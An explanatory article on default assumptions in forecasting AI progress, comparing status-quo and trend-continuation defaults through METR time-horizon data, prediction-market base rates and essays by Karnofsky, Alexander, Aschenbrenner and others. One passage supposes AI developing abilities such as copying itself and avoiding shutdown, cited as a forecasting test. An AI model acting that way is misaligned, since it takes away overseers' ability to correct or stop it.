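# Status-quo and trend-continuation defaults in forecasting AI progress

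## The two defaults and the forecasts they produce

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at some later date, and often also how those abilities will affect the economy and society. Companies use such forecasts to decide how many data centres to build, and governments to decide what to regulate and when. The forecasts differ enormously. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) cite two prominent pieces as examples of the range. They are "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems overtake humans within a few years, and "AI as Normal Technology", a forecast that AI will change the world at roughly the pace of earlier inventions.

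Forecasters of AI progress disagree partly about evidence, such as how well current systems do on a given test, and partly about what to assume by default. Suppose two people look at the same chart of rising AI capability. One assumes the world will stay much as it is, so anyone who predicts upheaval must make the case for it. The other assumes the line will keep rising as it has, so anyone who predicts a stall must make the case for that. They can agree on every fact and still make opposite forecasts because they disagree about who has the burden of proof.

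### Default forecasts, base rates and the burden of proof

A default forecast is what a person predicts before weighing any evidence specific to the case. It often comes from a base rate, or how often something happens in similar cases. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the example of a founder who announces that their startup will be the next Google. A listener may find no flaw in the business plan and still doubt the claim, because hardly any startups become like Google. The founder then has to explain what makes this startup different.

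Whoever departs from the default bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply the evidence. The term comes from law, where a court assigns the burden to one party by rule and sets the standard of proof partly according to which kind of mistake it most wants to avoid. Forecasting has no judge or fixed standard, so the comparison is loose. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky treats the burden as a starting probability that further evidence may or may not overcome.

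Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how large the burden is in a given case. In terms of odds it reads:

new odds = starting odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

If one startup in a million becomes the next Google, the founder needs evidence that is about a million times more likely if the startup will succeed than if it will fail, just to bring the listener to even odds.

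The burden of proof can also be light. Karnofsky defended the view that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, by 2036. As one possible default, he used an Open Philanthropy report that deliberately ignored nearly everything known about AI. It considered only how long people had been trying to build a machine with general intelligence, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guess for success by 2036 was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. Moving from 8% to 10% takes evidence only about 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't, and Karnofsky concluded that his burden was not enormous. Someone who started at one in a thousand would need evidence more than a hundred times as likely to reach the same 10%. People argue about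 the starting probability because it has such a large effect on how much evidence is needed.

Arguments about AI involve two competing default assumptions, each held unless there is strong evidence against it. The status-quo default is that things will stay roughly as they are, and the trend default is that a measured rate of growth will continue.

### The defaults as formulas

Both defaults become precise once there is a number to forecast. Let x(t) be the value of some quantity now, and let h be the number of periods (days, months or years) to look ahead. The status-quo default then gives the no-change forecast, in which the next value equals the last one:

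x(t+h) = x(t)

The trend default gives the trend forecast, which carries the recent growth rate g forward from the last value:

log x(t+h) = log x(t) + g·h

Here "log" is the natural logarithm. Adding a fixed amount to a quantity's logarithm multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, so the trend forecast describes exponential growth, in which the quantity grows by the same percentage every period and the absolute gains keep increasing. The doubling time T, which is how long the quantity takes to double, equals 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) divided by g, so the trend forecast can be written as x(t+h) = x(t) × 2^(h/T). Something that doubles every six months is four times as large after a year and about a thousand times as large after five years.

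Many forecasters want something between the two. A damped trend carries the recent growth rate forward but shrinks it by a fixed factor φ, somewhere between 0 and 1, in each period:

log x(t+h) = log x(t) + g·(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

The formula gives the trend forecast when φ is 1 and the no-change forecast when φ is 0. Any value in between limits the total growth the forecast can add. If φ is 0.9 and the periods are months, for example, the sum in the brackets never exceeds 9, so the forecast never adds more than nine months of growth at the old rate, however far ahead it extends.

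A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, then bends and levels off. Unlike a damped trend, which begins to slow at once, it can look like an unbroken trend for a long time. In the most common form, the logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is r·(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate and K the ceiling. At a tenth of its ceiling, the quantity is still growing at 90% of the initial rate, and in noisy data few people could tell the curve from a pure exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half. This is the inflection point, where absolute growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The bend is hard to see in advance, which strongly affects how long anyone should expect a trend to last.

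### METR's time horizon

In recent arguments about AI, the quantity in the formula has usually been the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

METR arrives at the number in several steps. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer program can score as passed or failed. It pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task; where it has no usable human times, it relies on an estimate. Then the AI system attempts every task several times. It tends to pass the short ones and fail the long ones,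 and METR fits a smooth curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(log H − log t)))

In this equation, p is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half. The curve is also a sigmoid, but it describes one system's success across tasks of different lengths at one moment, so its shape gives no information about whether progress will level off over the years. The calculation does not use the systems' release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential rise on METR's chart is therefore an observation rather than something built into the statistical method.

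The measure is easy to misread. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a five-hour horizon stands for an amount of serial human labour, not necessarily for how long the system works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR adds on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the human in the comparison has little background on the project, like a new hire, and that horizons in other kinds of work can be much longer or shorter. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

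The trend formula also treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step, which complicates extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. By their account, going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

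### Four forecasts from one measurement

In January 2026 METR (2026) published a revised set of horizons, Time Horizon 1.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours. METR also estimated how quickly the horizons of leading models had been doubling over each of three periods. Putting these figures into the formulas above gives the following forecasts for the longest horizon one year later.

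| Forecast | Models behind the growth rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | none | none | none | 5.3 hours |
| Trend | since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | about 19 hours |
| Trend | since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | about 37 hours |
| Trend | since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4-fold | about 93 hours |

For the second row, a year contains 365 ÷ 196.5, or about 1.86, doublings. This multiplies 320 minutes by 2^1.86, or about 3.6, which gives a little over 19 hours.

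The no-change forecast needs only the last value. The trend forecast also needs a window, the period of past data used to calculate the growth rate. Here the choice of window matters more than the choice between the two defaults: the slowest trend forecast is less than four times the no-change forecast, but the fastest is almost five times the slowest.

Choosing a window from the data is hard. A long one draws on more models and smooths out noise, but it may average together two periods with different rates. METR's series from 2019 also takes its values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the older edition of the test. A short window is closer to the present but rests on only a few models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, so the 37 hours could be anywhere from about 26 to 57. It gives no interval for the rate since 2024. In the older edition of the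 test, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and METR attributes the difference mainly to the change of tasks. People often quote a doubling time without its window, which causes confusion. For instance, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. METR's own figure for that chart was about seven months, and four is close to its later figure for models since 2023.

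The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the no-change forecast could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 hours. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. An extra term had made the fitted curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent models' values by up to 20%, according to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions. If Claude Opus 4.5 had lost the full 20% and the doubling times had stayed the same, the four forecasts would be about 4, 15, 30 and 74 hours. The correction changes the forecasts much less than the choice of window does.

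Later work suggests that growth rates are generally more certain than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for error in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a 10% change in doubling time matters when growth is fast. Applied to the 88.6-day doubling time, it turns the 93-hour forecast into a range of about 72 to 127 hours.

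Forecasters working from this data have had to make the same choice of window. On 14 January 2026 the Planned Obsolescence blogger, who has since joined METR, started from the same model, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The blogger raised the central guess to 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, when the next model came in at about 12 hours, the blogger already thought this forecast was much too low.

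A damped trend also requires the forecaster to choose a damping factor, φ. Setting φ to 0.9 a month lowers the three trend forecasts in the table to about 11, 15 and 25 hours. The forecasts also move closer together, because damping reduces the fastest growth the most. METR's table doesn't show whether 0.9 is the right value.

METR published an update to the test in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

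### Three positions

People who hold the status-quo default start from the top row of the table, or its equivalent for the world at large, and expect strong evidence from anyone who predicts a big departure. People who hold the trend default start from one of the lower rows and expect strong evidence from anyone who predicts a stall. A third group starts from neither default. They base their forecasts on what has been driving the growth, such as computing power, money, research labour and training methods, and on how long each of these can keep growing or improving.

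## The case for expecting little to change

The main argument for the status-quo default is that it is usually right. Jacob Zucker attacks the default in his essay *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, but he concedes that most predicted catastrophes never arrive and that expecting things to go on roughly as before is reasonable "for most questions on most days".

Status-quo forecasts do well partly because forecasting questions have deadlines, and a forecast of no change is correct whether the event comes late or never comes. If something has a 2% chance of happening in any given month, it has about a 6% chance of happening within three months and about a 22% chance within a year, so a forecaster who says "not by the deadline" will usually be right. Over ten years the chance is 91%. The default is therefore much safer for the next few months than for the next few decades, even when the monthly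 risk stays the same.

### From meme to forecasting rule

The best-known slogan for the status-quo default, "nothing ever happens", spread from the message board 4chan. The earliest example in *Nothing Ever Happens*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme, is a post of 26 July 2014 by a bored anonymous user begging for something to happen. Other users turned the complaint into a stock reply to predictions of upheaval. In April 2015 one user conceded that the others were right, because Russia had not blown up a volcano. By 2017 the phrase was circulating as a "daily reminder", and in June 2023 it did well on Twitter after the Wagner Group's rebellion in Russia fizzled out.

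Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens* describes a 2024 offshoot of the meme that added a bet. Just before some expected event, such as an Iranian attack on Israel, cartoon characters bet everything they have that nothing will happen.

In May 2025, the newsletter writer Byron Gilliam used the joke as investment advice. His Blockworks piece *Why investors should say 'no' more often* argued that people bet far too often on things happening. He took the slogan loosely, to mean that markets and life stay surprisingly stable under a constant stream of dramatic headlines. His evidence included a study of horse racing, in which bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for bets placed at random. He also cited a 2003 study of options that pay out when the American stock market falls. Traders had paid so much for them that they needed a crash the size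 of 1987's every nine months to break even, but only one crash that size has occurred.

### What a "No" is worth

The slogan can be tested on a large number of cases from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Each market is a question with "Yes" and "No" shares. A share pays one dollar if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise, so its price works roughly as a probability. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket, and its creator keeps losing money* reports that, according to Polymarket's own accuracy page, 73.3% of all resolved markets had ended in "No" and 26.7% in "Yes".

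On 12 April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released a trading bot built on that statistic. The bot, Nothing Ever Happens, buys "No" on non-sports markets. Crispin asked why anyone should predict the future when nearly three-quarters of markets resolve "No". The announcement went viral, although he had told his followers not to expect profits and had labelled the code as entertainment. Protos describes the bot as losing money but does not say how much. A screenshot Crispin posted at the launch showed a portfolio of only $2,859.

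Simple arithmetic shows why a high share of "No" results does not make the bet profitable. Suppose a "No" share costs 75 cents and "No" wins 73.3% of the time:

expected profit = 0.733 × 25 cents − 0.267 × 75 cents ≈ 18.3 − 20.0 = −1.7 cents

The buyer wins 73.3% of the bets but still loses about 2% of the money staked. The bet breaks even at a price of 73.3 cents and is profitable only below that. Anyone can look up the base rate, so a trader gains from it only if the price doesn't already reflect it.

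Crispin acknowledged that the bot had to buy below 73 cents in the long run, and said he had set its ceiling at 65 cents. But the 73.3% describes all markets together, and those where "No" is cheap end in "No" less often. Suppose that half of all markets are near-certainties that end in "No" 95% of the time, and the other half are close calls that do so 51.6% of the time. The overall share is 73.3%. A bot that refuses to pay more than 65 cents will find only close calls to buy, and will win 51.6% of its bets. If it pays 55 cents a share, it loses 3.4 cents on each, on average.

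The 73.3% also depends on how Polymarket writes its questions. It often splits a question with several possible answers into several yes-or-no markets. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that only one of several mutually exclusive conditions can resolve as true. An election with ten candidates therefore yields nine "No" results and one "Yes", even if the result brings major political change. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) counted an average of 2.4 traded markets per event, and 7.75 for weather events, although at least half of all events had only one.

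The wording of a question also determines whether "Yes" or "No" stands for the status quo. Polymarket runs "Nothing Ever Happens" markets, which bundle unlikely events, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and let people bet that none of them will occur. The edition on American military strikes resolved "No", meaning that at least one of the events had occurred.

A better test of the slogan is whether people who bet on unlikely events lose money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe took 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026 and calculated what each purchase in a resolved market would have earned if held until resolution. Shares that cost less than 10 cents lost 19.3%, while shares that cost 90 cents or more earned 0.83%. The 19.3% loss is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. It shrinks to 6.3% if every market counts equally, and becomes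 a 4.1% gain if related markets are grouped by event and every event counts equally. Long shots lost money in crypto and politics but made money in sport. Cheap shares can be "No" shares, so these results are about unlikely outcomes in general.

The evidence on "Yes" specifically comes from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for such bets. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades there and found that in markets about a single person or company, "Yes" cost more than it was worth at every price level. Edelstein (2026), in *Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*, reports that traders in these markets bought "Yes" about 61% of the time, and "Yes" won about 32% of the time. The traders on the other side, who post offers and wait for someone to accept them, won 63.4% of contracts. They lost more on a bad contract (23.13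 cents) than they gained on a good one (16.34 cents), but still made 1.91 cents per contract. Bets on the least likely outcomes are the worst deals. Jonathan Becker, in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, puts the expected return on a 1-cent "Yes" share on Kalshi at −41%.

People do seem to overpay for bets on dramatic outcomes, at least in some kinds of market. Slightly lowering the probabilities given to such outcomes will often improve a forecast. But those who bet against them make an average profit of only a cent or two, which suggests that most traders already know that dramatic outcomes usually don't happen.

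### Rules that are almost always right

A forecaster who repeats a well-known base rate is in much the same position as the bot. Scott Alexander made this point in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In one example, a security guard works at a pillow shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, and a rock with the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" on it could do his job. Alexander's futurist, who dismisses every announced breakthrough, has an excellent record for the same reason.

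The essay's longest example is an island with a volcano that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING", and the queen promotes them because they are confident and always right. After five hundred years only the rock's followers remain, and they are still giving reassurance when the volcano erupts. This is quite plausible, since such a volcano has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of staying quiet for 500 years, which would give advisers who know nothing a perfect record.

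Alexander worries mainly about false confidence. A person who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing is wrong may consult several experts, hear the same answer from each, and end up 99.999% sure. By Bayes' rule, that increase requires evidence that is about 100 times as likely when nothing is wrong as when something is. Experts who would give the same answer either way provide no evidence, however many of them agree.

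Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replied in *Rock is Strong* that the rock is useful. A guard who knows that noises are nearly always the wind can still react when he hears things being smashed. False alarms also do harm. Alexander describes a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing, and who misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz estimated that she would see 160,000 patients, and supposed that she would miss three cancers, one of which would have been fatal even if caught. On those figures, there is one avoidable death for every 80,000 patients she spares tests and perhaps needless treatment.

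When an event is rare, even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the lava changes colour in 90% of the years in which the volcano erupts and in 5% of the years in which it doesn't. In a year when the colour changes, the chance of an eruption is still only 1.8%. But that is about eighteen times the 0.1% chance estimated before the change. The default alone isn't enough to decide whether the queen should act, because that also depends on what an evacuation costs and how many people an eruption would kill.

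Mowshowitz also doubts that the dismissive futurist would come out ahead if anyone kept score, because a forecaster who gives everything near-zero odds does terribly as soon as one strange thing happens. Whether this is true depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and lower is better. On a thousand questions with one surprise among them, someone who says 0% every time scores 0.001000 and someone who says 0.1% every time scores 0.000999, so the Brier score barely penalizes false certainty. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would make the first forecaster's penalty infinite.

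The default is weakest when there are no similar cases to provide a base rate. Zucker gives the example of Covid-19. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox tweeted that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic. Zucker argues that experts facing something new too often keep assuming that nothing will happen until they have incontrovertible proof that it will. This habit is close to normalcy bias, the tendency to underrate a threat because one expects life to go on as usual.

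### The default applied to AI

Zucker counts AI among the things without a useful precedent, but people who hold the status-quo default think the precedents are good enough. Karnofsky states their argument clearly, though he ultimately rejects it. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two hundred years, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. If a change that large were coming, growth should already be speeding up, but when he wrote, it was stagnating in the most developed economies. He called this a reasonable perspective that made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. But he replies that growth has accelerated over most of economic history, so the forecast depends on which period counts as normal.

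A more demanding version counts centuries. Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15–30%. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of being the most important. He argues that this century is visibly unusual, partly because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Even after allowing for this, he starts from about 1 in 1,000. By his own estimate, the evidence must then raise the probability about a hundredfold, far more than the step from 8% to 10% in his forecast for 2036.

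Other forecasters expect little change by a specific date. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a 2025 response to "AI 2027", Taylor Gordon Lunt predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027. AI would not outperform most programmers or AI researchers or improve itself in any meaningful way, and it would have taken large numbers of jobs in only a few fields. Lunt did expect some change, such as AI staying on task for much longer without supervision and the market for AI companions at least doubling.

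Lunt's main reason for expecting little change is that large language models will plateau. Lunt argues that they are good at "shallow" thinking, which includes recall, arithmetic and step-by-step logic and makes up about 90% of human thought, but bad at "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. Lunt attributes this to the models' design, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers and the model must then compress its progress into a single word before starting again. Lunt admits that this rests on intuition from programming with the models. The argument also depends on how the models work, so it could fail if developers change the design. The status-quo default on its own doesn't require an opinion about how the models work.

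The other reason is distrust of long chains of estimates. Such chains are fragile, since ten steps that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all coming true. One step in the research behind "AI 2027" is the move from AI that outperforms the best programmers to AI that outperforms the best AI researchers. The forecasters listed four possibilities, gave them probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and assigned each a duration of between zero and five years. Lunt thought the nearly equal percentages looked like guesses. But Lunt also says that this step might take no time at all or might take millennia. Uncertainty that wide doesn't favour a late date over an early one, so the expectation that nothing will happen by 2027 has to come from the default or from the argument about a plateau.

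Forecasters who expect no general AI by 2030 often add that earlier predictions of it were wrong. Karnofsky answers this by citing an Open Philanthropy review of past AI forecasts. The reviewer concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate the hype in that period's best-known predictions. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term possibility, often because they had learned from the earlier failures. The second major period of hype, in the early 1980s, seems to have been about commercial "expert systems" for narrow purposes.

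On Karnofsky's reading, there has been about one wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI, and he sees little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today. That is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a long series of such waves, though even one is some evidence that people in the field can be too optimistic. Karnofsky also guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantive early critic, would have been persuasive at the time. Dreyfus's objections were about AI itself, so his success is a better reason to examine the details than to dismiss every forecast.

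Skilled forecasters also use the default. In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median probability was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from a different precedent, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups reasoned from past cases but disagreed about which cases AI resembles.

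The sceptics' default was a starting point that left room for large changes. Their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. But they expected the consequences to take much longer, with a median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future, against 2045 for the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that real demonstrations would shift the sceptics' views more than theory would. One of the strongest tests was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

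## The case for expecting the trend to continue

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) defends trend continuation as a default against people who respond to charts of rising AI capability by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees that they do. An epidemic slows once it runs out of people to infect, and AI progress will hit some limit too. But he argues that the slowdown need not come now, and he lists forecasters who kept predicting a bend in solar power or birth rates while the old trend continued.

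Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some particular worrying level. He argues that people who claim to understand what drives AI progress should have a model that accounts for how fast data centres are growing and algorithms are improving, and should be able to explain where existing models of AI timelines went wrong. He thinks people who treat AI as a black box should explain why they don't use Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so the law gives the trend about seven more years.

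The burden of proof is heavy partly because "never" is a strong claim. Someone who doubts only that AI will reach the worrying level by 2030 needs less evidence. Lindy's law also gives only even odds that the trend will last another seven years, so a sceptic can accept Alexander's default and still think the trend is as likely as not to stall before 2033.

Alexander's conclusion rests on an argument whose parts others had already made. Researchers have measured steady growth for years, and it has continued although critics have predicted its end several times. Individual techniques level off, but new ones have replaced them. A stall would break this pattern, so anyone who predicts one needs a reason.

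### Years of measured growth

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, called the trend extremely robust over roughly five years and said an exponential fits it very well. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at a horizon of 4 minutes. By February 2026 the longest horizon was about 12 hours, 180 times as long. METR first published its chart in March 2025, so the models it added over the following year tested the trend on new data. Growth over that year was, if anything, faster than the original chart's seven-month doubling time.

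The evidence is weaker at the longest horizons. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. That is too few to rank two similar models or detect a slight slowdown. Noise from so few tasks can't explain a 180-fold rise, but it could hide a recent change in the trend. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, warned that 12 hours was already close to the most that METR could measure.

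An older version of the argument extrapolates the inputs to AI systems. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By the estimates he used, the computing power used to train leading systems had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half. Algorithms had improved at about the same rate, so each year developers needed only about a third as much computing power as the year before to get the same performance. Multiplying the two gives what he called effective compute, which grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023.

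Aschenbrenner expected about five more orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold increase, by the end of 2027. He also expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them reason step by step. He concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". In a footnote he assigned the burden of proof much as Alexander would two years later, placing it on those who suggested that algorithms would suddenly stop improving after more than a decade of consistent progress.

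Researchers can estimate computing power and algorithmic efficiency, but Aschenbrenner relied on an analogy with children to translate them into abilities. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate. Someone could accept all his input trends and still doubt that the next jump would add as much ability as the last. He himself called the error bars large.

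### Predictions of a stall

In 2021, researchers released MATH, a set of difficult problems from high-school competitions, on which the best models scored about 5%. They wrote that making models bigger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Aschenbrenner recounts that models reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by the time he was writing. The researchers were partly right, because Google's Minerva reached 50% with help from a new method, in which the model answered each problem 64 times and its most common answer was used. But they wrongly expected new methods to take a long time to find.

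By 2024 the usual reason to expect a stall was a shortage of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one large archive of the public web holds only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that, without something new, progress would plateau despite the massive investment. But deep learning had overcome every supposed barrier of the previous decade, so he guessed that developers would find ways to learn more from less data, perhaps by having models practise on problems. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length before answering.

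In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had helped build the Go-playing system AlphaGo, responded to new claims that AI progress had slowed. In his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, he wrote that people see AI still making mistakes when it writes programs or designs websites, and conclude that it will never do these things as well as humans. They forget, he argued, that a few years earlier the idea of AI doing them at all was science fiction. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he drew on several sets of test results and compared the mood to early 2020, when commentators dismissed a pandemic that was already obvious from the growth in cases.

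Schrittwieser argued that a sudden stop would be extremely surprising after years of consistent improvement across many industries. He extended the trend and predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The longest time horizon METR had measured passed eight hours in February. This is good support for his extrapolation, although an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for eight hours.

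That same month, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers, fitted S-curves to METR's data and forecast a plateau in the near future. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models the day it came out. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats this as an amusing case of "exponential blindness", the habit of repeatedly underestimating how fast AI is improving. The essay also argues that some people who accept that change is coming still underestimate how large it will be.

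Each failed prediction of a stall shows that the trend continued past the predicted date. Ten people who predicted a stall in 2025 add only one observation, which a chart of the trend already includes. Their failure does show that people who find a limit tend to underestimate how soon others will get around it, which is a reason to discount the next such prediction. But sceptics can also list failed predictions. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted people who expect powerful AI soon to compare their case with the many failed predictions of doom, or of some new technology, by a given year, and to explain why the blind spots behind those predictions couldn't recur with AI.

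### How S-curves add up to a steady trend

The trend in AI progress can continue even when critics are right about the limits of a particular technique, as they often are. The trend combines the effects of many techniques, each with its own S-curve, so the total keeps rising if a new technique is taking off by the time an old one levels off.

The Pennsylvania researchers' own model splits METR's trend into two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for reasoning. They estimate that the first passed its inflection point just after o1-preview came out in September 2024, and that reasoning drove much of the improvement after that. They therefore agree with the trend's defenders that one technique has already taken over from another, but they disagree about what happens next because their model has no third curve to follow reasoning.

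Steady exponential growth can depend on new techniques arriving regularly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that each technique raises some measure tenfold over two years and then adds nothing more. If a new technique starts every two years, the measure grows a thousandfold in six years, with an average doubling time of about seven months. Each technique has to add ten times as much in absolute terms as the one before, so if the measure starts at 1, the first adds 9, the second 90 and the third 900. If a new technique starts only every four years, the average doubling time is 14 months, and each two years of growth are followed by two years without any. If no technique follows the third, the measure stays at 1,000.

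Trend continuation is also a safer default when progress comes in many small steps than when it depends on rare, large ones such as reasoning models, where a single delay could flatten the line for years. If tenfold growth comes from about 24 improvements of 10% each, one that arrives late barely shows on the chart. Improvements to algorithms seem to work more like this. Aschenbrenner observed that individual discoveries look random while the long-run trend is predictable, and his best data, from image recognition, show a steady rate from 2012 to 2021.

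### Who has to explain the next breakthrough

The trend could continue for another year without a new breakthrough, because the techniques already in use may have room left. If each technique eventually levels off, though, continuing for longer will require new ones. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that progress had come from a series of separate boosts, such as reasoning, agents and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Since most of these seemed to have plateaued, more research time alone was no reason to expect further progress. The commenter predicted a plateau by the end of 2025 unless there was another architectural breakthrough. METR's measurements show no such plateau, but one could still come later. Nothing guarantees that new inventions will arrive when the old ones run out, and AI research has been through long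 periods when progress disappointed and funding dried up.

Defenders of the trend reply that new techniques have arrived often enough to count as part of it. They don't have to name the next one, just as a life insurer doesn't have to know which customers will die next year. But the reply is weaker than this comparison suggests, because insurers can rely on averages only when they have many customers.

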